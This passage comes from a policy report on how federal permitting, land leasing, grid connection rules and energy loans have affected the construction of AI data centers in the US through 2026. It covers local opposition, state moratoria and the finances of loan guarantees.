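The EPA's main change, guidance issued in September 2025, could matter more. It allows developers to build the "core and shell" of a building, meaning foundations, steel and outer walls, before they have a New Source Review permit. They still need the permit before installing equipment that emits pollution, including its foundations and piping. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* estimates that the guidance could take months off a schedule. Suppose the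 permit takes ten months, the shell eight, and the turbines and interior another five. These steps take 23 months in sequence, but 15 if the developer builds the shell during the permit review. The developer risks owning an empty shell if the permit is never issued. The change doesn't help campuses whose emissions are too low to require the permit.

The agency had hoped to propose a rule to this effect by January 2026 and finish it by September, but it issued the proposal only in May (EPA 2026). The proposal would not change the requirements for the polluting equipment itself, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*. Also in May, the EPA encouraged its regional offices to review operating permits in less than the usual 45 days. But the public's 60 days to object still start when the full 45 would have ended, according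 to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*, so a quicker review does not bring legal certainty any sooner.

FAST-41 did not list its first project in the computing sector until June 16, 2026, nearly eleven months after the order. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) identifies the project as SB Energy's campus in Pike County, Ohio. The delay may reflect slow work by agencies. It may also mean that few data centers need enough federal permits to make the program worth joining.

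Congress could go further than the order. After the November midterms, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act was awaiting a vote in the House. The bill would narrow NEPA, shorten the time for lawsuits and make gas pipelines and power lines easier to build. It would also make data centers pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need. Rhodium Group, a research firm cited by Heatmap, calculated that the bill's power rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise total project costs by 10%. Developers might accept the higher costs to get power sooner. However, the bill would not change local zoning or state moratoria.

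### State and local decisions

Counties and towns decide through zoning whether a private site can hold a data center. In some states, a siting board must also approve large power plants and transmission lines. Executive Order 14318 gives no federal agency the power to overrule these local and state decisions. Most canceled data centers had failed to get a permit from a town, county or state, according to Heatmap.

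A local approval may not survive a court challenge. Prince William County, Virginia, had rezoned land for the Digital Gateway, one of the largest data center complexes ever planned, but a state court ruled against the project in August 2025 and an appeals court upheld that ruling, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*.

By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, and legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). New York began a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW that July. In November, voters in dozens of cities approved further limits or bans, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

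Texas matters more, because it has three of Stargate's seven original US sites and a large share of the country's other planned data centers. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new grid connections for data centers until the state's grid operator completed an audit. About 300 large projects faced possible delays, but many others fell outside his directive, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reported that he extended the pause to environmental permits in September.

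Some permitting has continued in Texas despite the pause. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 permitting actions that two watchdog groups identified in the weeks after Abbott's order. The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship in November, campaigned on a complete pause. Cleanview estimates that this could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned capacity, depending on how she carries it out. Much of that capacity has not moved beyond planning, but no federal permit reform could offset a pause on that scale.

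### Counting the canceled projects

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest estimate of what local opposition has stopped. Its data service, Heatmap Pro, continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news, and counts projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition. These cancellations totaled at least $260 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter. The number of canceled projects has since passed 100. Heatmap Pro had found two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

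The dollar total probably understates proposed investment, since only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. It also leaves out some projects that state moratoria have stalled. Other trackers use different definitions and get very different numbers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports figures from the firm Relae, which attributes seven of its 16 third-quarter cases to formal denials, four to zoning bans and five to developers' withdrawals. The first-quarter Heatmap Pro figures below come from Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026).

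| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | First quarter | Canceled | At least 20 | Over $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Third quarter | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |

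The projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in the first quarter would have drawn at least 3.5 GW, and developers' figures for them work out to about $12 billion per gigawatt. That is roughly the price of a data center without its chips, so the figures evidently exclude most of the computing hardware. At the same ratio, $260 billion corresponds to nearly 22 GW. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined facility power of about 20 GW, converted from IT power.

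The country has lost less than 22 GW of future computing, because opposition usually stops projects early, when many lack a tenant or a power supply and would have failed anyway. A cancellation that follows a protest may also have another cause. The developers of Project Jarvis, a 1 GW campus in Florida and the largest cancellation of the first quarter, lost a planning board vote in October 2025 but did not withdraw until February, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed AI regulation.

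Blocked developers also tend to try elsewhere. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* quotes Professor Aldrich as saying that those facing organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." Construction starts were still rising in October 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. Relocation still takes time, because a new site needs its own zoning approval and grid study. For now, local opposition probably mainly delays projects and shifts them to counties with less resistance. If more large states followed Texas, developers would have fewer places to go.

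### Whether federal promotion has fed the opposition

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly since the order. In a poll in Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*, more than seven in ten Americans opposed a new data center near their home, up from just over four in ten the previous fall. More than half of respondents held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices.

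Federal support has given opponents of data centers a political target. Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Democratic candidates ran midterm ads tying Republicans to data centers, and some of the ads were about tax cuts for the industry. Polling in Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) shows that Americans see the tech industry as having an unusually firm hold over the Trump administration. According to the same article, though, data centers probably did not change many votes.

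None of this shows that federal promotion caused the rise in opposition to data centers. Electricity prices and the number of proposed sites would have provoked resistance under any president, and some Republicans have joined it. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, wants a statewide moratorium, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). Federal promotion probably made the opposition more partisan and somewhat larger, but local effects look like the main cause.

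Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center in the summer of 2026. The Bureau of Land Management then sought to let the developer build on federal land next to the town. In McCracken County, Kentucky, home of the Paducah site, local officials wanted the project. But according to Heatmap, they lost leverage to negotiate strong benefits for the community because it was going on federal land.

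## Federal land and connections to the power grid

Few of the data centers now planned are on federal land, but local bans and slow grid connections could make it more attractive. Some of the government's old industrial and military sites already have high-capacity power lines, and towns have less authority to block projects there.

### Sites offered and sites taken

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers and aimed to have them operating by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). That July it chose four to open first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) reports four solicitations for developers.

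Paducah and the Portsmouth site in Ohio, both former uranium enrichment plants, now have developers. Officials expected construction at Portsmouth to start in 2026. For Paducah, the Department of Energy gave a completion date of 2031 but no starting date. Brookfield's Paducah campus would need 1.8 GW. NextEra plans to build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, and would send surplus power to the regional grid. The announced investment is more than $100 billion, or about $56 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost. The power plants and batteries explain some of the difference, and the companies may also be counting more expensive chips.

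Military bases are at an earlier stage. Executive Order 14318 lets the secretary of defense competitively lease land to data center developers. The law governing these leases requires a fair market price but allows payment in kind, such as power for the base. The Army's offer of land at nine installations dates only from December 2026, and the developers it chooses will still need leases, environmental reviews, power and tenants. Bazilian and Owens (2026) conclude from the early record in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that control of a federal site removes one obstacle but leaves these harder steps.

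### What a federal site saves and what it costs

Developers on federal land save mainly by reusing what previous users left behind. Paducah, for example, has transmission capacity, water, fiber-optic lines and open ground that once served a very large industrial user of electricity. A developer can also negotiate with one owner instead of dozens.

Building on federal land may also reduce local control. According to the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, federal facilities are generally immune from state permit requirements unless Congress clearly waives that immunity, as it did in the Clean Air Act. A campus with gas turbines therefore still needs an air permit. Federal ownership also does not determine who may sell power on the land, so Paducah's contract needs approval from Kentucky regulators.

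Building on federal land can have large drawbacks. A federal lease normally requires an environmental review that a private site might avoid. At Paducah, builders have to work around a cleanup of radioactive and chemical waste, and lenders will want to know who pays if digging exposes more waste. Military bases restrict access and can impose further security rules. Many federal sites also lack the power equipment that a large campus needs. A RAND review from the fall of 2026, cited by Heatmap, found that the infrastructure for many of these sites could cost as much as the data center itself.

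Earlier that year, RAND had rated power availability at 17 Energy Department sites in *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026). Most showed only moderate potential. The best were Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, but the department chose neither for its first four sites. It may have had good reason, since both are working nuclear weapons plants, but developers can't necessarily get the sites with the best power availability.

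### Conditions on federal leases

President Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed in January 2025, required the defense and energy departments to each find at least three federal sites for AI data centers. Companies would have competed for leases and paid the full cost of building. The winners would have had to supply enough new low-carbon power for their data centers, follow federal standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, and buy a suitable share of American-made chips. They would also have had to agree to evaluations of the national security risks of AI models developed on the sites.

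President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Energy Department had invited bids, so its conditions never applied to any developer. The replacement order, as printed in the Federal Register, has no clean power requirement, and its section on federal land does not mention evaluating models. It makes military leases subject to "security and force protection considerations" but sets no security standard for AI developers on Energy Department land. Individual leases could still include one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) urged the department to put security first when choosing sites.

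The better a federal site is than the best private alternative, the more the government can demand from a developer. Suppose a federal site lets a developer open a 1 GW campus six months earlier, and the developer expects to earn $2 billion a year from it. The developer would then accept conditions costing up to about $1 billion. Security measures that added 3% ($900 million) to the campus's $30 billion cost would fall just within that limit. If a clean power rule delayed opening by a year, the developer would build elsewhere. If more states ban data centers, private alternatives will get worse and the government will be able to demand more.

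A lease is also an awkward way to control an AI company. The department's announcement of the Paducah campus did not name an AI developer as tenant. Any rule about models in the government's lease would also have to be included in Brookfield's contract with that tenant. Even then, the tenant could train its most sensitive models elsewhere and use Paducah only to serve customers. After construction, the government's strongest penalty would be to end the lease, but lenders would be reluctant to finance a campus they could lose that way. Smaller penalties, agreed in advance, would be more credible.

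### How a large site joins the grid

A developer starts by telling the local utility where the campus will be, how much power it will need and how quickly demand will grow. The developer usually pays a deposit. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand, with any one major line or power plant out of service. If a line would overheat or the voltage would fall too far, they work out which upgrades would solve the problem. A further study sets the cost and timetable of each upgrade.

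The developer then signs a connection agreement and provides money or collateral. The utility orders transformers and circuit breakers, builds a substation and any new lines needed, and then connects the campus in stages.

A study can take months, but a new high-voltage line often takes many years. Studies also depend on one another, because engineers have to assume which earlier applicants will build. When one withdraws, the utility may have to redo the studies for others. Developers make this worse by applying in several places for the same project. Such duplicate and speculative requests inflate the apparent demand for power, as ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) points out.

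A data center with a grid connection still needs enough power plants in the region. New plants wait in their own queue, which held about 2,290 GW of proposed generation and storage at the end of 2024, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The median project completed between 2018 and 2024 took around 4.5 years from its connection request to operation. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* forecasts less than 10 GW of new gas power a year in 2026 and 2027, with growth only from 2028.

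A data center can shorten its wait for a grid connection by agreeing to draw less power from the grid at peak times. For example, if a region's lines can safely carry 3 GW and existing customers use 2.4 GW at the yearly peak, a 1 GW campus would exceed the limit by 0.4 GW, but perhaps only for a few dozen hours a year. If the owner agrees to cut demand or run its own generators in those hours, the utility can connect the whole campus before building a new line. The engineer Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, expects customers who can do this to get power faster.

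### The federal rule on large loads

Connecting a data center to the grid involves both federal regulators, who oversee long-distance transmission and wholesale power, and states, which oversee retail sales. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to begin work on a national rule, according to the University of Oklahoma's *AI Data Centers and Tribes*. Wright's proposal covered connections above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system and included quicker studies for customers willing to reduce their demand when asked.

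On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued "show cause" orders requiring six grid operators to defend their current rules or propose better ones. FERC had found that those rules appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Commissioner David LaCerte promised that FERC would impose solutions if the operators failed to find their own. The orders don't cover most of Texas, because its main grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

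The operators replied in November. According to Howland, their filings proposed flexible connections, clearer cost rules and terms for customers who bring their own power supply, as well as PJM's plan for a single one-year study. These are still proposals, so the orders have not yet changed the terms for connecting a data center.

FERC has already shown how hard it will be to write rules that survive. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM projects that data center demand in its region alone could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

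### PJM's emergency purchase of new power

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The auction for the year beginning in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short of its target. PJM had already agreed with governors and the White House on the outline of a one-time purchase from new plants, and it filed a detailed plan in the summer of 2026.

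Under the plan, PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years. That could help a plant's owner borrow money, since ordinary auctions guarantee income for a much shorter time. The average price could be no higher than $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, covering the whole shortage would cost about $1.4 billion a year:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion.

For a campus with 1 GW of facility power, the charge would be about $200 million a year, or 3% of the site's total annual cost in Epoch AI's model.

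FERC largely accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay. In a rare filing at FERC, the Energy Department then pressed PJM to track whether each planned data center opened, shrank or disappeared, so that the right customers would pay for new plants (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). The amended plan assigns costs based on the growth of large loads in each area (PJM, 2026). Bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, with results in May, so the program had bought no power as of early December 2026.

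The purchase may also turn out to be small. Utilities have lowered their forecasts for data center demand, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need only 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The drop from 6,831 to 630 MW is less than 4% of PJM's summer peak of around 160 GW, so a modest change in forecast demand can nearly erase the shortage. If the new forecasts are too low, data centers could face a shortage that PJM no longer planned for.

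### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Technology companies promised at the White House in March 2026 that their data centers would not raise other customers' bills. A Senate resolution reproduced on congress.wiki (2026) dates the pledge to March 4. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to pay for new power plants and grid upgrades, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*.

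The pledge is voluntary and does not specify a number of megawatts. It has influenced how companies present projects, and perhaps how they design them. The Energy Department, for example, describes Paducah's surplus generation as consistent with the pledge. But companies that wanted to build quickly already had good reason to pay for their own power. Heatmap points out that federal law did not let data centers take on some of the costs their owners had promised to cover.

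A House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act in July 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, said that it "codifies" the pledge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. This overstates the bill as PYMNTS describes it, because states would have to consider making large users pay all the costs of serving them but could decide not to.

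### Power plants off the grid

Developers can avoid much of this process by generating their own electricity. Their plants can be off-grid, with no connection to the public network, or "behind-the-meter", on the customer's side of the utility's meter. A customer with a behind-the-meter plant may still draw some power from the grid. Meta, for example, is building 400 MW of private gas generation in Ohio for a data center that will use 1 GW.

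A widely repeated count from June 2026 listed at least 57 off-grid plants proposed or under construction for individual data centers, with a combined capacity of 73,000 MW. Traders Union's *U.S. off-grid gas plants accelerate to power AI data centers* traces the count to a Reuters report based on Cleanview data. Only two plants were running, one at xAI's site outside Memphis and one for Vantage Data Centers in Ashburn, Virginia. More than a dozen projects had won approval in under a year, so permits were not the main obstacle.

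Later counts include more kinds of plant. The second row below comes from Axios' *Future of Energy*.

| Count | What it includes | Planned | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview data, reported by Reuters | Off-grid plants for individual data centers | 57 plants, 73 GW | 2 plants |
| Axios | Data centers with on-site power | 59 sites, about 90 GW | 4 sites |
| Heatmap | On-site gas plants | More than 150 GW | About 5 GW |

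Heatmap counts another 16 GW under construction. Even if developers finish all of that, about six-sevenths of the announced gas capacity would remain unbuilt. Some of it has no customer. Cleanview found in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* that work had stopped for months at Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas because the company could not raise money without a tenant. Still, 5 GW is substantial compared with the roughly 20 GW of facility power at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

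Making a power plant reliable without a grid connection is expensive. Suppose a 1 GW campus runs on twenty 50 MW turbines, and each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. All twenty would be working only 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). Four spare turbines would give the campus full power about 99.4% of the time, but the owner would have to buy 20% more machines and would still lack full power for around 50 hours a year. A grid spreads this risk over hundreds of plants. By July 2026, reliability worries and local opposition were already causing trouble for off-grid projects, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

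### The 2026 permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) could bring some of these developers back to the grid. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, 2026, the House passed it 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later, according to Joule Post.

Some of the law's permit provisions took effect immediately. Opponents now have 150 days to challenge a federal environmental review, so FAST-41's two-year limit is no longer an advantage. If a court finds a mistake in the review, the project can continue while the agency corrects it. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures.

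For data centers, the electricity provisions matter more. Utilities and grid operators must plan and build a larger transmission network, and developers can more easily get federal approval for power lines that states reject. Data centers must pay upfront for grid upgrades, which protects other customers if a campus fails. States or utilities may also auction spare grid capacity to data centers instead of giving it to whoever applied first. Data center owners must report their energy use to the federal government.

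Before the bill passed, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs under it, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The extra $35 billion is only slightly more than the cost of one 1 GW campus. Rhodium Group's 10% estimate also looks plausible, since doubling the price of power would add about 7% to annual costs in Epoch AI's model.

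The law does not require developers to return to the grid. New transmission lines take so long to complete that few planned under the law are likely to carry power before the 2030s, which is too late for campuses due to open in 2028.

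## Federal loans and loan guarantees

Since 2025, the Energy Department has lent tens of billions of dollars to companies that build power plants and transmission lines, which cost billions before they earn any revenue. None of this lending pays for data centers or computers. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that federal credit could help finance those too, but she withdrew the idea the same day.

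### How a guarantee makes a project cheaper

A lender sets its interest rate partly to cover the chance that the borrower will not repay. If a federal guarantee shifts that risk to taxpayers, the lender can accept a rate closer to what the government pays. Without a guarantee, the lender wants the owners to put in a lot of their own money, called equity, because the owners lose that money before the lender loses any. A guarantee makes this protection much less important, so the lender will also finance a larger share of the project.

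Consider a $10 billion project, roughly the price of the site and buildings for 1 GW of facility power. The rates are illustrative.

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $7 billion at 9% | $8.5 billion at 5.5% |
| Equity | $3 billion at 15% | $1.5 billion at 15% |
| Yearly interest | $630 million | $468 million |
| Yearly return to owners | $450 million | $225 million |
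| Total cost of capital | $1,080 million (10.8%) | $693 million (6.9%) |

The guarantee saves almost $390 million a year. If the owners still borrowed only 70%, the lower rate alone would save $245 million. The rest comes from replacing equity with cheaper debt. The owners also need half as much of their own money, so a developer with $3 billion could start two projects instead of one. For a young company with more demand than it can finance, that may matter more than the lower interest rate.

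The example somewhat overstates the benefit of a guarantee. Owners usually want a higher return when a project carries more debt, since a small shortfall can wipe out their investment. If they wanted a 20% return, capital would cost 7.7%. The Energy Department's main guarantee program also covers at most 80% of a project's cost. Based on Epoch AI's model, even the full $390 million is only about 6% of the yearly cost of a 1 GW campus, including its computers. A company as rich as Google would probably build even without a guarantee.

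### What the public takes on

The expected cost of a guarantee is the probability of default times the loss if a default happens. Suppose the borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the government would then recover half of the $8.5 billion by selling the site:

10% × $4.25 billion = $425 million.

If the government guaranteed five such projects for the same AI tenant, the expected cost would be about $2.1 billion, but the tenant's failure could cost more than $21 billion at once. Empty data centers would also sell for little just after a collapse in demand for AI, so the government might recover much less than half. Private lenders charge extra for the risk of losses in bad times, which explains part of the gap between 9% and 5.5%. Taxpayers would bear that risk without necessarily being paid for it.

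The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to budget for the expected cost of loans and guarantees. An agency estimates what it will pay out and take in over the life of a loan or guarantee, and converts the net amount to today's money using Treasury interest rates. Congress must provide that sum before the agency commits, unless the borrower covers it with a fee. In the example, ignoring discounting, $425 million of budget would support $8.5 billion of debt. Before the act, the budget recorded only cash payments and receipts when they occurred, so a guarantee appeared to cost nothing until the borrower defaulted, and a direct loan appeared to cost as much as a grant.

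A weakness of the act is that an overly optimistic first cost estimate lets an agency lend more without limiting what taxpayers may eventually pay. Agencies revise their estimates every year, and the Treasury covers any increase without a new vote in Congress. The Congressional Budget Office also publishes "fair-value" estimates, which include the price private lenders would charge for risk and are usually higher.

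In practice, loans and guarantees overlap. The Energy Department's guarantees mostly cover loans from the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, so the government is both lender and guarantor.

### The "backstop" dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company carry more debt on top of its equity. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she replied "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop. She added that the White House had consistently let OpenAI give its views on AI questions, including a guarantee. Late that evening she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". OpenAI had by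 then signed $1.1 trillion of agreements with chip and cloud companies, so guaranteeing even a small part could have exposed taxpayers to very large losses.

On November 6, Sam Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," as Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building U.S. chip factories, but he called that "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", in a passage quoted by PYMNTS. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). Sacks reasoned that the country had at least five leading AI developers and that others would replace any that failed.

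OpenAI's documents support Altman only in part. In an October 27 letter, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, had asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers, to expand the supply of materials such as copper and electrical steel. He argued that direct funding could cut waits for transformers, switchgear and cables from years to months. He also wanted federal loans for transmission lines. He did not request loans or loan guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, but he did want Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers.

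OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published the month before, went further. It supported wider US loan guarantees so that AI companies could "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale", and listed cheaper financing for those companies as one of the benefits. If the government guaranteed AI companies' loans for chips, taxpayers would bear the risk that those companies fail, rather than only the risk that a chip factory fails. Chips and servers make up about two-thirds of a data center's cost. Friar's remark was therefore fairly close to what OpenAI had published in September, and Altman's distinction was less clear than he made it sound.

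Some critics overstated what OpenAI had requested. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee described the company as requesting guarantees or grants that could prop up its investments in commercial data centers, which Lehane had not done in October. Senator Elizabeth Warren was more careful, telling OpenAI she was concerned that it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees".

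As of early December 2026, the administration had announced no federal guarantee for an AI company's data centers. This policy could change, since Executive Order 14318 allows loans and guarantees for data center projects. Companies have turned to private guarantors instead. Nvidia, for example, proposed to guarantee financing for an OpenAI campus in Ohio but cut its initial commitment from as much as $250 billion to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

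### Federal loans for power

The Energy Department's lending office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, has more than $289 billion in loan authority, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. The table covers its main loans for electricity. A conditional loan is a statement of intent, and the borrower receives no money until it meets technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions. The dates for Crane and Duane Arnold are the owners' targets.

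| Date | Borrower and purpose | Amount (up to) | Status | Expected date of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Holtec: restart the 800 MW Palisades reactor, Michigan | $1.52 billion | Closed under Biden | Late 2025 at first; still not running in October 2026 |
| October 2025 | American Electric Power (AEP): 5,000 miles of lines in five states | $1.6 billion | Closed | None given |
| November 2025 | Constellation: restart the 835 MW Crane reactor, Pennsylvania | $1 billion | Closed | 2027 |
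| February 2026 | Southern Company: build or upgrade over 16 GW of plants, plus lines | $26.5 billion | Closed | None given |
| June 2026 | Westinghouse and utilities: parts for ten reactors, 11 GW | $17.5 billion | Conditional | Mid-2030s |
| July 2026 | AEP Texas: about 100 transmission projects | $3.26 billion | Closed | None given |
| September 2026 | NextEra: restart the 615 MW Duane Arnold reactor, Iowa | $1.9 billion | Closed | Early 2029 |
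| October 2026 | Constellation: 1.1 GW more from existing reactors | $5 billion | Conditional | None given |
| October 2026 | Alliant: power plants and grid, Iowa and Wisconsin | $5.1 billion | Closed | None given |
| November 2026 | Grid United: Wyoming Intertie transmission project | $2.8 billion | Conditional | None given |

Excluding Palisades, the Trump administration had closed about $39 billion of these loans and conditionally promised another $25 billion. Bloomberg Law's *US Awards $1.6 Billion Loan for AEP Transmission Projects* (2025) describes the first of them, which followed a review of the whole lending program. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Loans* lists the latest entries.

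Two-thirds of the closed lending went to Southern Company. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) presents this package mainly as a saving for electricity customers in Georgia and Alabama. The department expects it to cut Southern's interest bill by more than $300 million a year, about 1.1% of the amount lent. The Texas loan will similarly save customers about $685 million over 30 years, an average of 0.7% of the loan a year, according to the department's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026). Large regulated utilities can usually borrow without help and recover approved costs from their customers, so they would probably have built most of these projects anyway. The loans make the power cheaper but may not bring it much sooner.

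AEP Texas said its projects could help add 41 GW of new load through 2030, largely from data centers, according to Latitude Media. That is twice the facility power of all the sites Epoch AI covers. The figure depends on customers who may never build, in a state that has since paused many new connections. The lines will also serve oil and gas fields in West Texas, so only a small part of the 41 GW, if any, can be attributed to the loan.

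The reactor restarts could help sooner because existing reactors are quicker to bring back than new ones are to build. Together the three plants would supply 2,250 MW with up to $4.42 billion in federal loans, and Microsoft and Google have long-term agreements tied to two of them, according to EconoTimes' *DOE Lists Up to $4.42 Billion in Loans* (2026). The restart dates are still uncertain. Palisades has missed its first target by about a year, and Duane Arnold still needs licensing approvals, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

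The October loans fund both new output and upgrades to existing plants. *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes work at eight Constellation plants in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania. *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW* (Walton, 2026) gives a total of 3.7 GW for the two companies, which leaves about 2.6 GW for Alliant.

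Under the $17.5 billion reactor program, each of five projects could borrow $3.5 billion to buy parts for two reactors, once Westinghouse and its partner had each committed $500 million. Westinghouse, which has letters of intent from seven possible partners, would help buy the parts at a fixed price. The Department of Energy (2026) expects bulk ordering to bring the reactors forward by up to three years. That would add as much as 33 gigawatt-years of power, but all of it in the 2030s. The utilities would still need to finance construction, which is by far the larger expense.

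The office has also changed what it will finance. Power Magazine reports that the office has restructured, revised or eliminated more than $83 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden years, including $9.5 billion for wind and solar. This may have slowed the addition of new power, because solar farms and batteries often take less time to build than large gas plants, which face long waits for turbines.

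### Solyndra, Tesla and Vogtle

The solar company Solyndra is the best-known failure among federal energy loans. The Energy Department guaranteed $535 million for its California factory in 2009. Solyndra made cylindrical panels that needed no silicon, and it lost its advantage when the price of ordinary silicon panels collapsed. In early 2011 the department gave new private investors priority over the government for repayment, hoping their money would save the company. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, and taxpayers lost most of the roughly $528 million it had drawn.

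Tesla received a $465 million loan in 2010 to produce electric cars and repaid it in 2013, nine years early. The Energy Department had also negotiated rights to buy about three million Tesla shares for less than $9 each, but these lapsed because Tesla repaid early. The department could first have used them in late 2018, when they would have been worth roughly $1 billion, nearly twice the loss on Solyndra.

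The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, are a closer comparison for today's lending, and they use the same Westinghouse design as the ten planned reactors. The department guaranteed about $12 billion of their owners' debt, including $3.7 billion added in 2019, two years after Westinghouse, which was also the main contractor, went bankrupt. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original cost of about $14 billion. The borrowers have kept paying, so taxpayers have not lost money on the guarantees, but Georgia's electricity customers have covered much of the overrun. Energy Secretary Chris Wright blames poor planning, supply problems and the pandemic, and expects reactors ordered in volume to do much better, according to McDermott and Daly.

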